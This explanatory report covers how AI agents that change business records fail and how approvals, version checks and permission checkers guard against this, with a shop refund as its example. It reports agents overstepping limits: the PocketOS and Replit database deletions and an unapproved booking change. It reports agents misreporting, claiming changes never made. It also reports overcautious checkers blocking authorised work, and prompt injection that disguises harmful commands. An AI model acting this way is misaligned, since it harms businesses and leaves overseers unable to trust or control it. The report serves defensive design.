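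The models called from 1.18 times (DeepSeek-v3) to 2.39 times (DeepSeek-v4-Pro) as many tools as necessary. They rarely made extra calls for precise requests, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for vague ones. Some of the extra calls may have been sensible guesses, since a vague request had the same minimal list of tools as its precise version. But people who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted and only 12% wanted.

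Telling the model exactly which tools it could use lowered the average ratio to 0.96, and the model still called 95% of the tools it needed. Looser lists were much less effective, because models used the spare permissions roughly in proportion to how many there were. An exact list is hard to write before the user has asked anything. When the model reviewed its planned calls and removed those it couldn't justify, unnecessary exposure of private data fell by 43%, but the model also removed some calls that the task needed.

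OverAct measures unnecessary reads, not writes, but its results are a good argument for offering the assistant few tools at a time. For example, when a customer asks about delivery, a shop's software can offer the tool that reads his order and withhold the refund tool until he asks for a refund.

### What permission checks cost

Strict checks can block legitimate work. In the airline test, Kang and colleagues also tried ToolGuard, which checks writes with fixed code. It raised success from 87% to 97% on tasks that required preventing a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43% to 21% on tasks that required making a permitted one. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) makes the general point that measuring only how often forbidden changes are prevented can't distinguish a careful check from one that blocks everything. Each test of a forbidden refund should therefore be paired with a matching test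 in which the refund is due.

Checks by a second model also take time and money. PolicyGuide's verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task and made conversations more than five times as long. In the shop tests, the average conversation went from 35 seconds to over three minutes, including the simulated customer's time. Fixed code runs almost instantly, but it can lengthen a conversation by requiring extra steps. The gate on the bank's tools more than doubled the cost per task, to about two cents.

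Someone also has to keep the rules and labels current. If each passage in an index carries its own list of permitted readers, reorganising a department can mean updating thousands of passages. An outdated rule is especially hard to get around when it is built into a tool, because the tool enforces it every time. Suppose the shop updates its returns page to 45 days but leaves 30 in the refund tool's code. The assistant will find the new rule, tell the member that he qualifies and then fail to refund him. The shop can avoid this by storing the time limit once, in a settings table that both the returns page and the refund tool read.

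## Human approval before records are changed

The $120 refund for the boots is above the assistant's $100 limit, so an employee has to decide whether to approve it. Her approval protects the shop only if she can see what the software is about to do and the software then does exactly that.

### From proposal to commit

A careful system handles the refund in five steps:

1. The assistant proposes the write by producing a call to the refund tool.
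2. Software outside the model holds the call, reads the live records and shows the employee what would change.
3. The employee approves, edits or rejects the proposal.
4. After an approval, the software checks the records and the approval again.
5. It commits the change, meaning that it makes the change permanent, exactly once, and logs who approved it.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent that acts by writing code. Separate software scans that code for sensitive operations, such as database writes, and pauses until a person confirms them. In the demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the software holds the code for approval.

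For the boots, the employee might see this:

| Record | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Order 10482 (brown boots), status | Delivered | Refunded |
| Order 10482, amount refunded | $0 | $120 |

The evidence goes underneath: the purchase date from the order record, the customer's membership record and the 45-day rule with its start date. If she edits the amount, the software has to check the new proposal against the shop's limits again.

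The software should build this display from the tool call and the database. Many coding agents instead ask the user to approve the agent's own summary. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) explains that an attacker who plants instructions in a file or web page can get the agent to describe a harmful command as harmless. Weng proposes a separate program that works out what the command does and displays that.

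Showing users what they are approving is hard when the agent can run any command. Weng's prototype gave no warning for 10% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. It also marked 87% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, so it would have interrupted the user almost constantly. A call to a refund tool is much easier to display because it has only a few inputs, each with a known meaning.

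Reviewers need to know what an action will do more than they need to see the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the damage in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In an experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who saw the consequence of the pending action decided faster than reviewers who got the same evidence as a log. They also seemed to approve fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

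### Tying the approval to one exact change

Suppose the employee approves $120 and the model then sends a call for $1,200. To catch this, the software can write the approved details (order, amount, card and record version) in a fixed format and compute a hash, a short value that changes if any character changes. Before paying, it computes the hash of the actual call in the same way and blocks the payment if the two hashes differ.

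Even an identical call can have a different effect later, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls "stale consent". For example, an employee might approve a call to a tool named refund_latest_order to refund a customer's boots. If the customer buys a $900 coat before the call runs, the shop will refund the coat instead. The software should therefore replace "latest order" with the order number for the boots, such as 10482, before the employee sees the proposal.

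Approval checks in widely used products have failed in two ways. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the user hadn't approved, such as running a command with arguments that the approval prompt had hidden. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved it.

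### Checking again at the last moment

An approval can wait in a queue for minutes or hours. Suppose the software prepares the proposal at 14:00, a colleague refunds the boots by telephone at 14:03, and the employee clicks "approve" at 14:10. If the software relies on what it read at 14:00, it refunds the boots again and the customer receives $240.

A version number prevents this. The database raises the number each time the order changes, and the software makes its write conditional on the version that the employee saw:

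```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded_amount = 120, status = 'refunded', version = 8
WHERE order_id = 10482 AND version = 7
```

The colleague's refund has already moved the order to version 8, so this command finds no matching row and changes nothing. Checking the version and changing the row have to be one indivisible operation, as they are here, because otherwise another change could happen between them.

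Checking the order's version doesn't reveal changes elsewhere. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that someone approves for payment shortly before the company blocks the vendor. The invoice is unchanged, but the approval should no longer count. An approver may also change her mind.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called commit-time authorisation, which requires at least one complete justification to still be valid when the write takes effect. A complete justification includes an approval that nobody has withdrawn, the facts the approval depended on, the completion of any earlier steps, and an exact match between the approved change and the actual one.

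A single approval must be both live and for the current version of the record. Suppose one manager approves a refund at version 7 of an order. The order then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund for that version but later withdraws her approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval names the current version, each manager's approval will satisfy one check, even though neither is a live approval for version 8.

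Models do not reliably detect such changes on their own. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through the task. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised write in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the service reported what had changed, the figures fell to one and zero. The models could not have discovered some of the unannounced changes, which is a good reason to put the check in the service that makes the write. Services with that check rejected every unauthorised write, and the check added less than a millisecond on average.

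If the approvals and the orders are in different systems, it is hard to check everything in one operation. The approval system can then issue a pass that works once, for one exact change. The pass should expire soon, because a manager who withdraws her approval may be too late to stop a pass already issued.

Payments also need protection against duplicates. If the shop's connection fails just after its software asks the payment company to refund $120, the software can't determine whether the money went out. It should send the request with a one-time key, such as "refund-10482-a91f", and reuse that key when it tries again, because a new key for each attempt would remove the protection. A payment company that supports such keys recognises the repeat and returns the first result without paying twice.

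Voiding an approval after any change can mean more prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, reduce the number of prompts by recording which parts of an approval depend on which facts. In one of their examples, a user authorises flights for two passengers, and the second passenger's fare rises above the agreed limit. The software prompts the user only about that fare and keeps the first passenger's approval.

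### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. Techzine reports that, according to founder Jer Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing) when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it on its own.

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it the widest access Railway offers, and used it to send a single command to delete the storage volume. Railway's API, through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion immediately. The same deletion through Railway's website would have been reversible for 48 hours.

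The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway recovered the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

An approval screen protects a database only if every write has to pass through it. If an agent can delete records by another route, no one has the chance to approve or refuse the deletion. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough either. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

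Delayed deletion works even when nobody reviews the action beforehand, because it leaves time to notice a mistake. A shop can also hold each approved refund for an hour before sending the money, and log the old values of changed records so that an employee can restore them. Restoring them needs a version check too, or it could overwrite a correct change that someone made in the meantime. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or issuing a gift card that the customer has already spent.

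### Which writes need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions into those that software always blocks, those it allows automatically and the rest, which go to a person. The sorting depends on how likely a mistake is, how much damage it would do and whether anyone could undo it.

A rough calculation combines all three. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, L the money the shop would lose for good if a wrong one went through, and c the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer catches. Each review costs r in staff time. The reviewer also rejects a share f of good proposals, which costs d each time. Review is worthwhile when

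p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × f × d

Suppose 3% of proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of those but also rejects 2% of the correct ones. If a review costs $2 and a wrong rejection costs $10, review pays for itself when the possible loss is above about $104. If the shop can usually recover half of a mistaken refund, that means a refund above about $209. If there is some sign of trouble and the chance of a mistake is 15%, review pays for itself when the possible loss is above about $21.

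A shop with these costs might use the following limits:

| Total refunded on the order | Ordinary case | Doubtful or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $20 | Assistant alone | Assistant alone |
| Over $20, up to $100 | Assistant alone | Customer service employee |
| Over $100, up to $250 | Customer service employee | Manager |
| Over $250, up to $500 | Manager | Manager and finance |
| Over $500 | Manager and finance | Manager and finance |

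The first column includes any earlier refunds on the same order. "Doubtful" might mean that two records give different purchase dates or that the customer has had several recent refunds. Software should test for these conditions, and the model may add a reason for doubt but not remove one. A proposal that breaks a fixed rule, such as one for a second refund on the same boots, should never reach a reviewer.

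### A rested reviewer and a tired one

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are wrong. The reviewer in the calculation above catches 70% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the 970 good ones. A tired reviewer catches only 30% of the wrong ones but rejects the same number of good ones.

| | Rested reviewer | Tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong proposals passed | 9 | 21 |
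| Good proposals wrongly rejected | 19 | 19 |
| Share of all proposals approved | 96.0% | 97.2% |

All 970 good proposals also have to wait for the reviewer, who needs nearly 17 hours to check every proposal, good and bad, at a minute each. The tired reviewer causes the same delay but stops less than half as many mistakes.

Reviewing fewer proposals can therefore stop more errors. If the shop's rules pick out the 200 riskiest proposals and these include 20 of the 30 wrong ones, a rested reviewer will stop 14 of those 20, wrongly reject about four good proposals and finish in under three and a half hours. The other 16 errors go through, which is fewer than the 21 that get past the tired reviewer.

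### How people actually approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Rates this high are often a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many, but they don't prove it on their own, since most of the commands are probably safe. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 97.0% of proposals, almost the same share as the tired reviewer.

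Someone has to plant known errors to measure how many a reviewer catches. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the 30 wrong refunds would stop about four.

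Anthropic published this when it was making an automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, since they were working in a test environment. An employee who sees "$0 → $120" may well do better than a tester who sees a line of code. However, the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its participants approved 40% to 67% of the prompts in which an agent was overreaching, depending on the set-up.

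In 80 of the 290 file-damage reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. A shop's software therefore shouldn't stop asking for approval just because a user has approved fifty changes in a row.

Approvers are prone to automation bias as well as fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency, even among experts, to accept a computer's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten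 suggestions correct to build trust, much as a long run of good refund proposals would. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that a more recent randomised study found the same bias in the diagnoses of physicians who used a language model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving a refund takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form, the shop is encouraging its staff to approve. The shop can make both equally easy. It can also copy Anthropic's method by occasionally adding a false proposal to the queue, with the payment disabled, to see how many its reviewers catch.

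### Automatic approvers and unstated rules

Because human reviewers tire, several coding agents now let a second language model, called a permission checker, approve actions in the user's place. In Anthropic's study, the checker blocked 89% of the planted commands, while human testers approved most of them. Those commands were obviously dangerous, but it is much harder for a checker to catch an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target.

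Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on such cases. The agents received routine jobs, such as cancelling computing tasks or deleting old files, and an answer key listed which objects they were allowed to change. The researchers measured two kinds of error:

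- miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions
- false-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions

By these measures, the rested reviewer in the refund example has a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 2%. The three checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of authorised ones. They showed no statistically significant ability to tell the two groups apart.

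The checkers approved out-of-scope actions because they didn't have the rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit, and the checker approved deleting someone else's files.

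A stronger model still works from the same incomplete request. When the researchers gave Codex's recorded decisions to a stronger model, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the check and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks also rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions. Giving the checker information about the objects didn't reduce misses overall. A checker told that a file belongs to a colleague can't use that fact if it has no rule about colleagues' files.

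The researchers then added a sentence or so to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Misses, rule unstated | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, rule unstated | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs a little from the original runs because the checkers made each decision again. Both kinds of error fell, though Codex's drop in false blocks could be chance. Making a checker stricter usually reduces one kind but increases the other. Once the checkers had the rules, information about the objects became useful. When several models took the same test, adding tool outputs cut misses from 9% to 2%. When the agents themselves received the rules and restarted the jobs, none proposed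 an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

These results are close to a best case because Yang and colleagues took complete, correct rules from the answer key and the benchmark deliberately leaves requests vague. People writing their own rules may leave gaps. In an early sample from the user-authored policies study, participants who wrote their own permission policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one, although only 16 people in that sample wrote policies.

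Anthropic found a similar weakness in real use. An earlier version of its checker missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

A shop has unstated rules too. If a manager tells the assistant to refund everyone whose boots arrived damaged last week, she may assume this excludes orders shipped by another seller. An experienced employee would catch refunds for those orders in the approval queue, but a new employee or an automatic checker probably wouldn't. Once someone writes the exclusion down, both can apply it, and the refund tool can enforce it without relying on either of them.

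## One request from start to finish, and how reliable such systems are

On 20 November 2026 the customer logs in and writes, "I bought these boots 34 days ago. Can I get a refund?" The table follows his request through each part of the shop's system. The last column lists what a model would have to guess if it had only its training.

| Step | What the system does | What the model alone would have to guess |
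|---|---|---|
| Identity | The login gives the software the customer's ID. | Who is asking |
| Rule in force | A search limited to rules valid on 20 November finds the 45-day rule for members, which also covers October purchases. | The time limit, which may still be 30 days in its weights |
| Live records | Read-only queries find that he is a member and bought the boots for $120 on 17 October (order 10482), with no refund so far. | His membership, the date, the price and any earlier refund |
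| Decision | The model compares 34 days with 45 and proposes a $120 refund to the card that paid. | Whether he qualifies, because it lacks the facts above |
| Permission check | Code confirms that the order is his and that $120 is above the assistant's $100 limit. | How much it may refund |
| Approval | An employee sees the proposed change and its evidence, and approves it for version 7 of the order. | Whether an employee would agree |
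| Commit | The software confirms that the order is still at version 7, pays once and saves version 8. | Whether any money went out |
| Answer | The model reports the refund, with the rule, its start date and a link. | The source and its date |

The final reply might be: "I've refunded $120 to the card you used. Members can return goods within 45 days of purchase (returns policy, in force since 1 November 2026), and you bought these boots on 17 October." The software should hold this reply until the payment company confirms the refund.

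In this system, post-training matters most at the decision step, where the model has to apply the rule only to members, count from the purchase date and pick the right order.

### How errors add up

Each step sometimes fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the assistant finds the right rule 95% of the time, reads the record correctly 98% of the time, applies the rule correctly 93% of the time and fills in the refund call correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four steps go right is

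0.95 × 0.98 × 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.84

About one request in six therefore goes wrong, although no single step fails more than 7% of the time.

Whether errors at different steps are independent makes a limited difference here, because the success rate is between 83% and 93% either way. It can be as high as 93%, the rate of the weakest step, if errors tend to affect the same requests. If no request has more than one error, the error rates add up to 17% and the success rate falls to 83%.

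The next table shows what would happen if the shop made one step perfect and left the others alone.

| Step | Current rate | Overall success if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule | 95% | 88.4% |
| Reading the record | 98% | 85.7% |
| Applying the rule | 93% | 90.3% |
| Filling in the call | 97% | 86.6% |

Making the model apply rules perfectly would help most because that is the weakest step. But a one-point gain at any step adds about the same amount overall, between 0.86 and 0.90 percentage points. The shop should therefore start with the step that is cheapest to improve. Adding missing dates to its policy pages may cost much less than switching to a better model.

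Human reviewers catch some of the remaining errors at the approval step. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, 840 go right, 80 end in a wrong proposal and 80 in a wrong refusal. A rested reviewer who catches 70% of wrong proposals, as in the earlier example, will stop 56 of the 80. If she also corrects those 56, 896 requests end well, minus up to 17 good proposals that she rejects by mistake. This improvement is nearly as large as the one from eliminating all errors in the weakest step.

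However, she never sees the 80 wrong refusals, because a refusal doesn't change any record or need approval. If the assistant applies the old 30-day rule and tells the customer that he is four days too late, the case never reaches her queue. The shop needs another way to find these errors, such as a button that sends any refusal to an employee.

### Success on every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show whether an assistant handles the same request correctly every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If its chance of success on task i is θᵢ and there are M tasks, then

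pass^k = (θ₁ᵏ + θ₂ᵏ + … + θ_Mᵏ) / M

If every request has an 84% chance of success, pass^4 is 50% and pass^20 is 3%. But if the assistant always succeeds on 84 kinds of request out of 100 and always fails on the other 16, its average and its pass^20 are both 84%.

A shop gets the same kind of request from many customers, even if each customer asks only once. In the first case, any of those customers might get a wrong outcome. In the second, the shop can identify the 16 difficult kinds of request and send those to employees.

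### τ-Knowledge

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested whole requests in the simulated bank that Lim and colleagues also used to study unauthorised writes. Each of the 97 tasks requires, on average, about 19 of the bank's 698 documents.

The agent starts with 14 tools. It can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents, so a failed search can leave it unable to act. A language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

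Shi and colleagues varied what the agent could read:

| Documents available to the agent | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | About 2% (average) |
| All 698, in the context window | About 12% (best model) |
| All 698, through search | 25.5% (best model) |
| Only those the task required | 39.7% (best model) |

The 2% comes mainly from two tasks that check whether the agent avoids inventing missing information. Pasting in the whole collection, about 195,000 tokens, worked worse than searching it, so a shop may still need search even if its model has a large context window.

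Retrieval was only part of the problem. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 75% of the tasks with its best search method and still failed 60% when given exactly the right documents, typically about 5,000 tokens of text. Scores were lower still on pass^4, which requires success on all four attempts at a task. The best pass^4 was 13.4% with search, and 26.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus with the right documents.

The researchers had language models explain the failed attempts and then grouped the explanations. These four kinds cover a little under half of the failures:

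- **Poor searches and unjustified assumptions (about 23%).** A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards.
- **Products that affect one another (about 14.5%).** The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus for holding a certain card, although another account pays more without it.
- **Steps in the wrong order (about 5%).** A customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise his credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, but the agent follows the order in which he asked.
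- **Too much trust in the customer (about 4%).** A customer says that the bank has approved all his disputes, and the agent credits the money without checking. The system had just reported that a dispute was still under review.

The shares are rough because they depend on a language model's diagnosis. The simulated customers don't seem to be a major cause, since reviewers found serious customer errors in only four of 194 conversations.

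Newer models do much better. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same framework. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. These scores are about twice the best March score with search, and higher than the best score with the right documents supplied.

Some of the difference may come from the set-up. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, and may use a different search tool, a different model as the customer or different limits on each attempt. It also adapted EnterpriseOps-Gym, another test that grades the final state of databases, to run in its own agent software (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the March experiments, changing only the search method moved Claude 4.5 Opus's score between 17.8% and 24.7%. That effect is large but much smaller than the rise since then, so most of the improvement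 is probably real. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the best model at the July 2026 launch, Claude Fable 5, also scored 51%.

### ThinkingBox

A score of 51% could mean that an agent always fails the same half of the tasks, or that it fails every task about half the time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using ThinkingBox, a test system from Microsoft. They tested 18 models on 507 workflows in online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two companies' internal help desks. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times, and every attempt started from the same records.

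Software then compared the final database with the correct one and rejected missing, wrong or extra changes. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows why this check matters. An agent told a traveller that it had added his request for a quiet room, but his booking's special requests field was still empty.

Most failures looked like finished work: in 81% of the failed attempts across 12 of the models, the agent had called a write tool at least once and ended the conversation normally. A manager who read only the agent's closing message would probably have accepted many of these attempts.

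The next table shows how four of the models did:

| Model | Average success | Tasks always passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks, or 47.5%, in all 20 attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would pass only 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, of tasks all 20 times, which is less than one of the 507. Its failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. The 106 tasks it never passed are about a fifth of the total but account for 62% of its failed attempts.

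This clustering has several consequences for a company that tests its own assistant.

Repeating the same tasks does little to improve an estimate of average performance. The standard error of Claude Opus 5's average was 1.9 percentage points, roughly what 600 independent attempts would give, although the model made 10,140. A company that can do 1,000 test runs will estimate its assistant's average performance better with 1,000 different requests than with 50 requests repeated 20 times. It still needs some repeats to find the requests that the assistant handles correctly only some of the time.

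Retrying also helps with only some failures. A second attempt may succeed on one of the 160 tasks that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passed, but probably not on one that it failed 20 times. In a live system, a second attempt can do harm because the first may already have changed a record.

Models with similar average scores can need different safeguards. The averages for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. A shop using GPT-6 Astra could have employees handle the kinds of request it never completes. Kimi-K3 can complete nearly every task but often fails when it tries the same one again, so the shop would have to check far more of its work.

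Even 20 successes in a row don't prove that a task is safe. An agent that fails 10% of the time still has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

Published pass^20 scores for the same set of attempts can also differ depending on how they are calculated. Counting only the tasks with 20 successes gives GPT-5.4 a score of 25.2%. Li and colleagues instead raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a pass. This gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6%.

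In about 80% of failures, averaged across models, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition. That share may overstate tool problems, because the researchers gave each failure one label and checked for tool problems first. Still, some of these failures should be easy to detect in use, since the company's software receives every error that a tool returns.

These success rates don't predict how an assistant will do in a real company. Li and colleagues based the workflows on confidential business cases but don't present them as a representative sample. The simulated customers were always cooperative and never changed their minds, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones, but a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply and a medium reasoning setting may have lowered some models' scores. The test checked what the agent told the customer in only 30 of the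 507 tasks. In the others, an agent could change the right records, describe the change wrongly and still pass.

### Training on the final state of the records

Further training can reduce failures like these. Microsoft (2026), which introduces another test called STATE-Bench, argues that customer support agents fail because they make mistakes in procedures, such as skipping policy checks, rather than because they forget facts. Post-training can teach agents to follow procedures.

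Li and colleagues used ThinkingBox's check as the reward in reinforcement learning for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The model attempted each training task eight times, earning 1 point for each attempt that passed every check and 0 otherwise. Comparing the attempts taught the model nothing if all eight earned the same reward, so the researchers chose 187 tasks that the model passed only some of the time. None were among the 507 test tasks.

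After 50 training steps, the results on the test tasks were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes one of the improvements. A traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. The other records were also correct in 19 of those, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community.

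This is close to the best case for post-training, because the reward measured exactly what a business wants and the training tasks came from the same kinds of work as the test. The trained model had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, a strong result for a model of its size.

But the trained model still failed at least once on 400 of the 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 241 tasks every time, more than twice as many as the trained model. After training, the number of tasks the model could pass at all fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training mostly made it repeat methods it already sometimes used, which is valuable for a shop but doesn't help with tasks it can't do at all.

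It is also uncertain how far the improvement would carry over to other companies. PyTorchKR points out that the test covers different areas from the training according to Microsoft's blog post, but the same areas according to the documentation published with the code. The 187 training tasks are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with the test. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* gives some reason for optimism. In it, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer support company and report that its new skills generalised beyond the training tasks. They work for Surge AI, which built that simulation as part of a suite of training environments.

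The trained Qwen model still used tools to look up the booking, payment and policy in each conversation, so the experiment shows that post-training can improve how a model uses live records, not that it can replace them. A fixed check in the booking tool would also have stopped the unauthorised change, for any model and without any training. But the check alone wouldn't have taught the model to ask for approval and leave the support ticket in the right state, so a company that can use both the check and post-training has good reason to.

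### What to record and measure in service

A company can't tell from public tests how often its own assistant fails, so it needs records that let it reconstruct each request. For the boots request, the log should include the version of the returns policy the model received, the time of each database reading, the proposed refund, the result of every check, the name of the employee who approved it and the change the software made. These logs contain customers' details, so they need their own access limits.

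The shop can calculate several useful measures from them, though each can mislead:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | Share of claims in a sample that their cited passages support | An old page can fully support a wrong answer. |
| Age of sources | Share of answers that cite a rule the shop had already replaced, and the delay in live data | The age of a page alone says little, since an old rule may still apply. |
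| Abstentions | Share of requests that the assistant declines or passes to a person | A low share may mean that it guesses. |
| Blocked writes | Share of proposed changes that a check or a reviewer stops | Zero may mean a careful model or a check that isn't running. |
| Reversed writes | Share of completed changes that employees later undo | Employees may never notice some mistakes. |

The shop should calculate these separately for each kind of request, because failures cluster. Suppose employees reverse 100 of the assistant's 10,000 changes in a month, or 1%. If all 100 were among the 500 exchanges for another size, the assistant gets at least a fifth of those exchanges wrong, and the shop should stop letting it handle them alone.

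Blocked writes also need review, because the block may be a mistake. An employee can review a sample each week and sort it into correct and mistaken blocks. She should review a sample of refusals in the same way, since wrong refusals don't appear among the blocked or reversed writes. For stale and out-of-scope results, she can compare the rule the model received with the one that applied to the customer.

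Each confirmed failure can become a test that the shop runs whenever it changes the model, the search or a policy. Testers often compare new replies with one saved correct reply, but two good replies may share few words. Microsoft's *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (2026) recommends using criteria for each task instead, and having people who know the work refine them over time. For a refund, the criteria might be that the order record shows the right amount, that the reply cites the rule in force and that it doesn't promise when the money will arrive. Someone has to update the criteria along with the policy, because a test that still requires "30 days" will mark the correct answer wrong.
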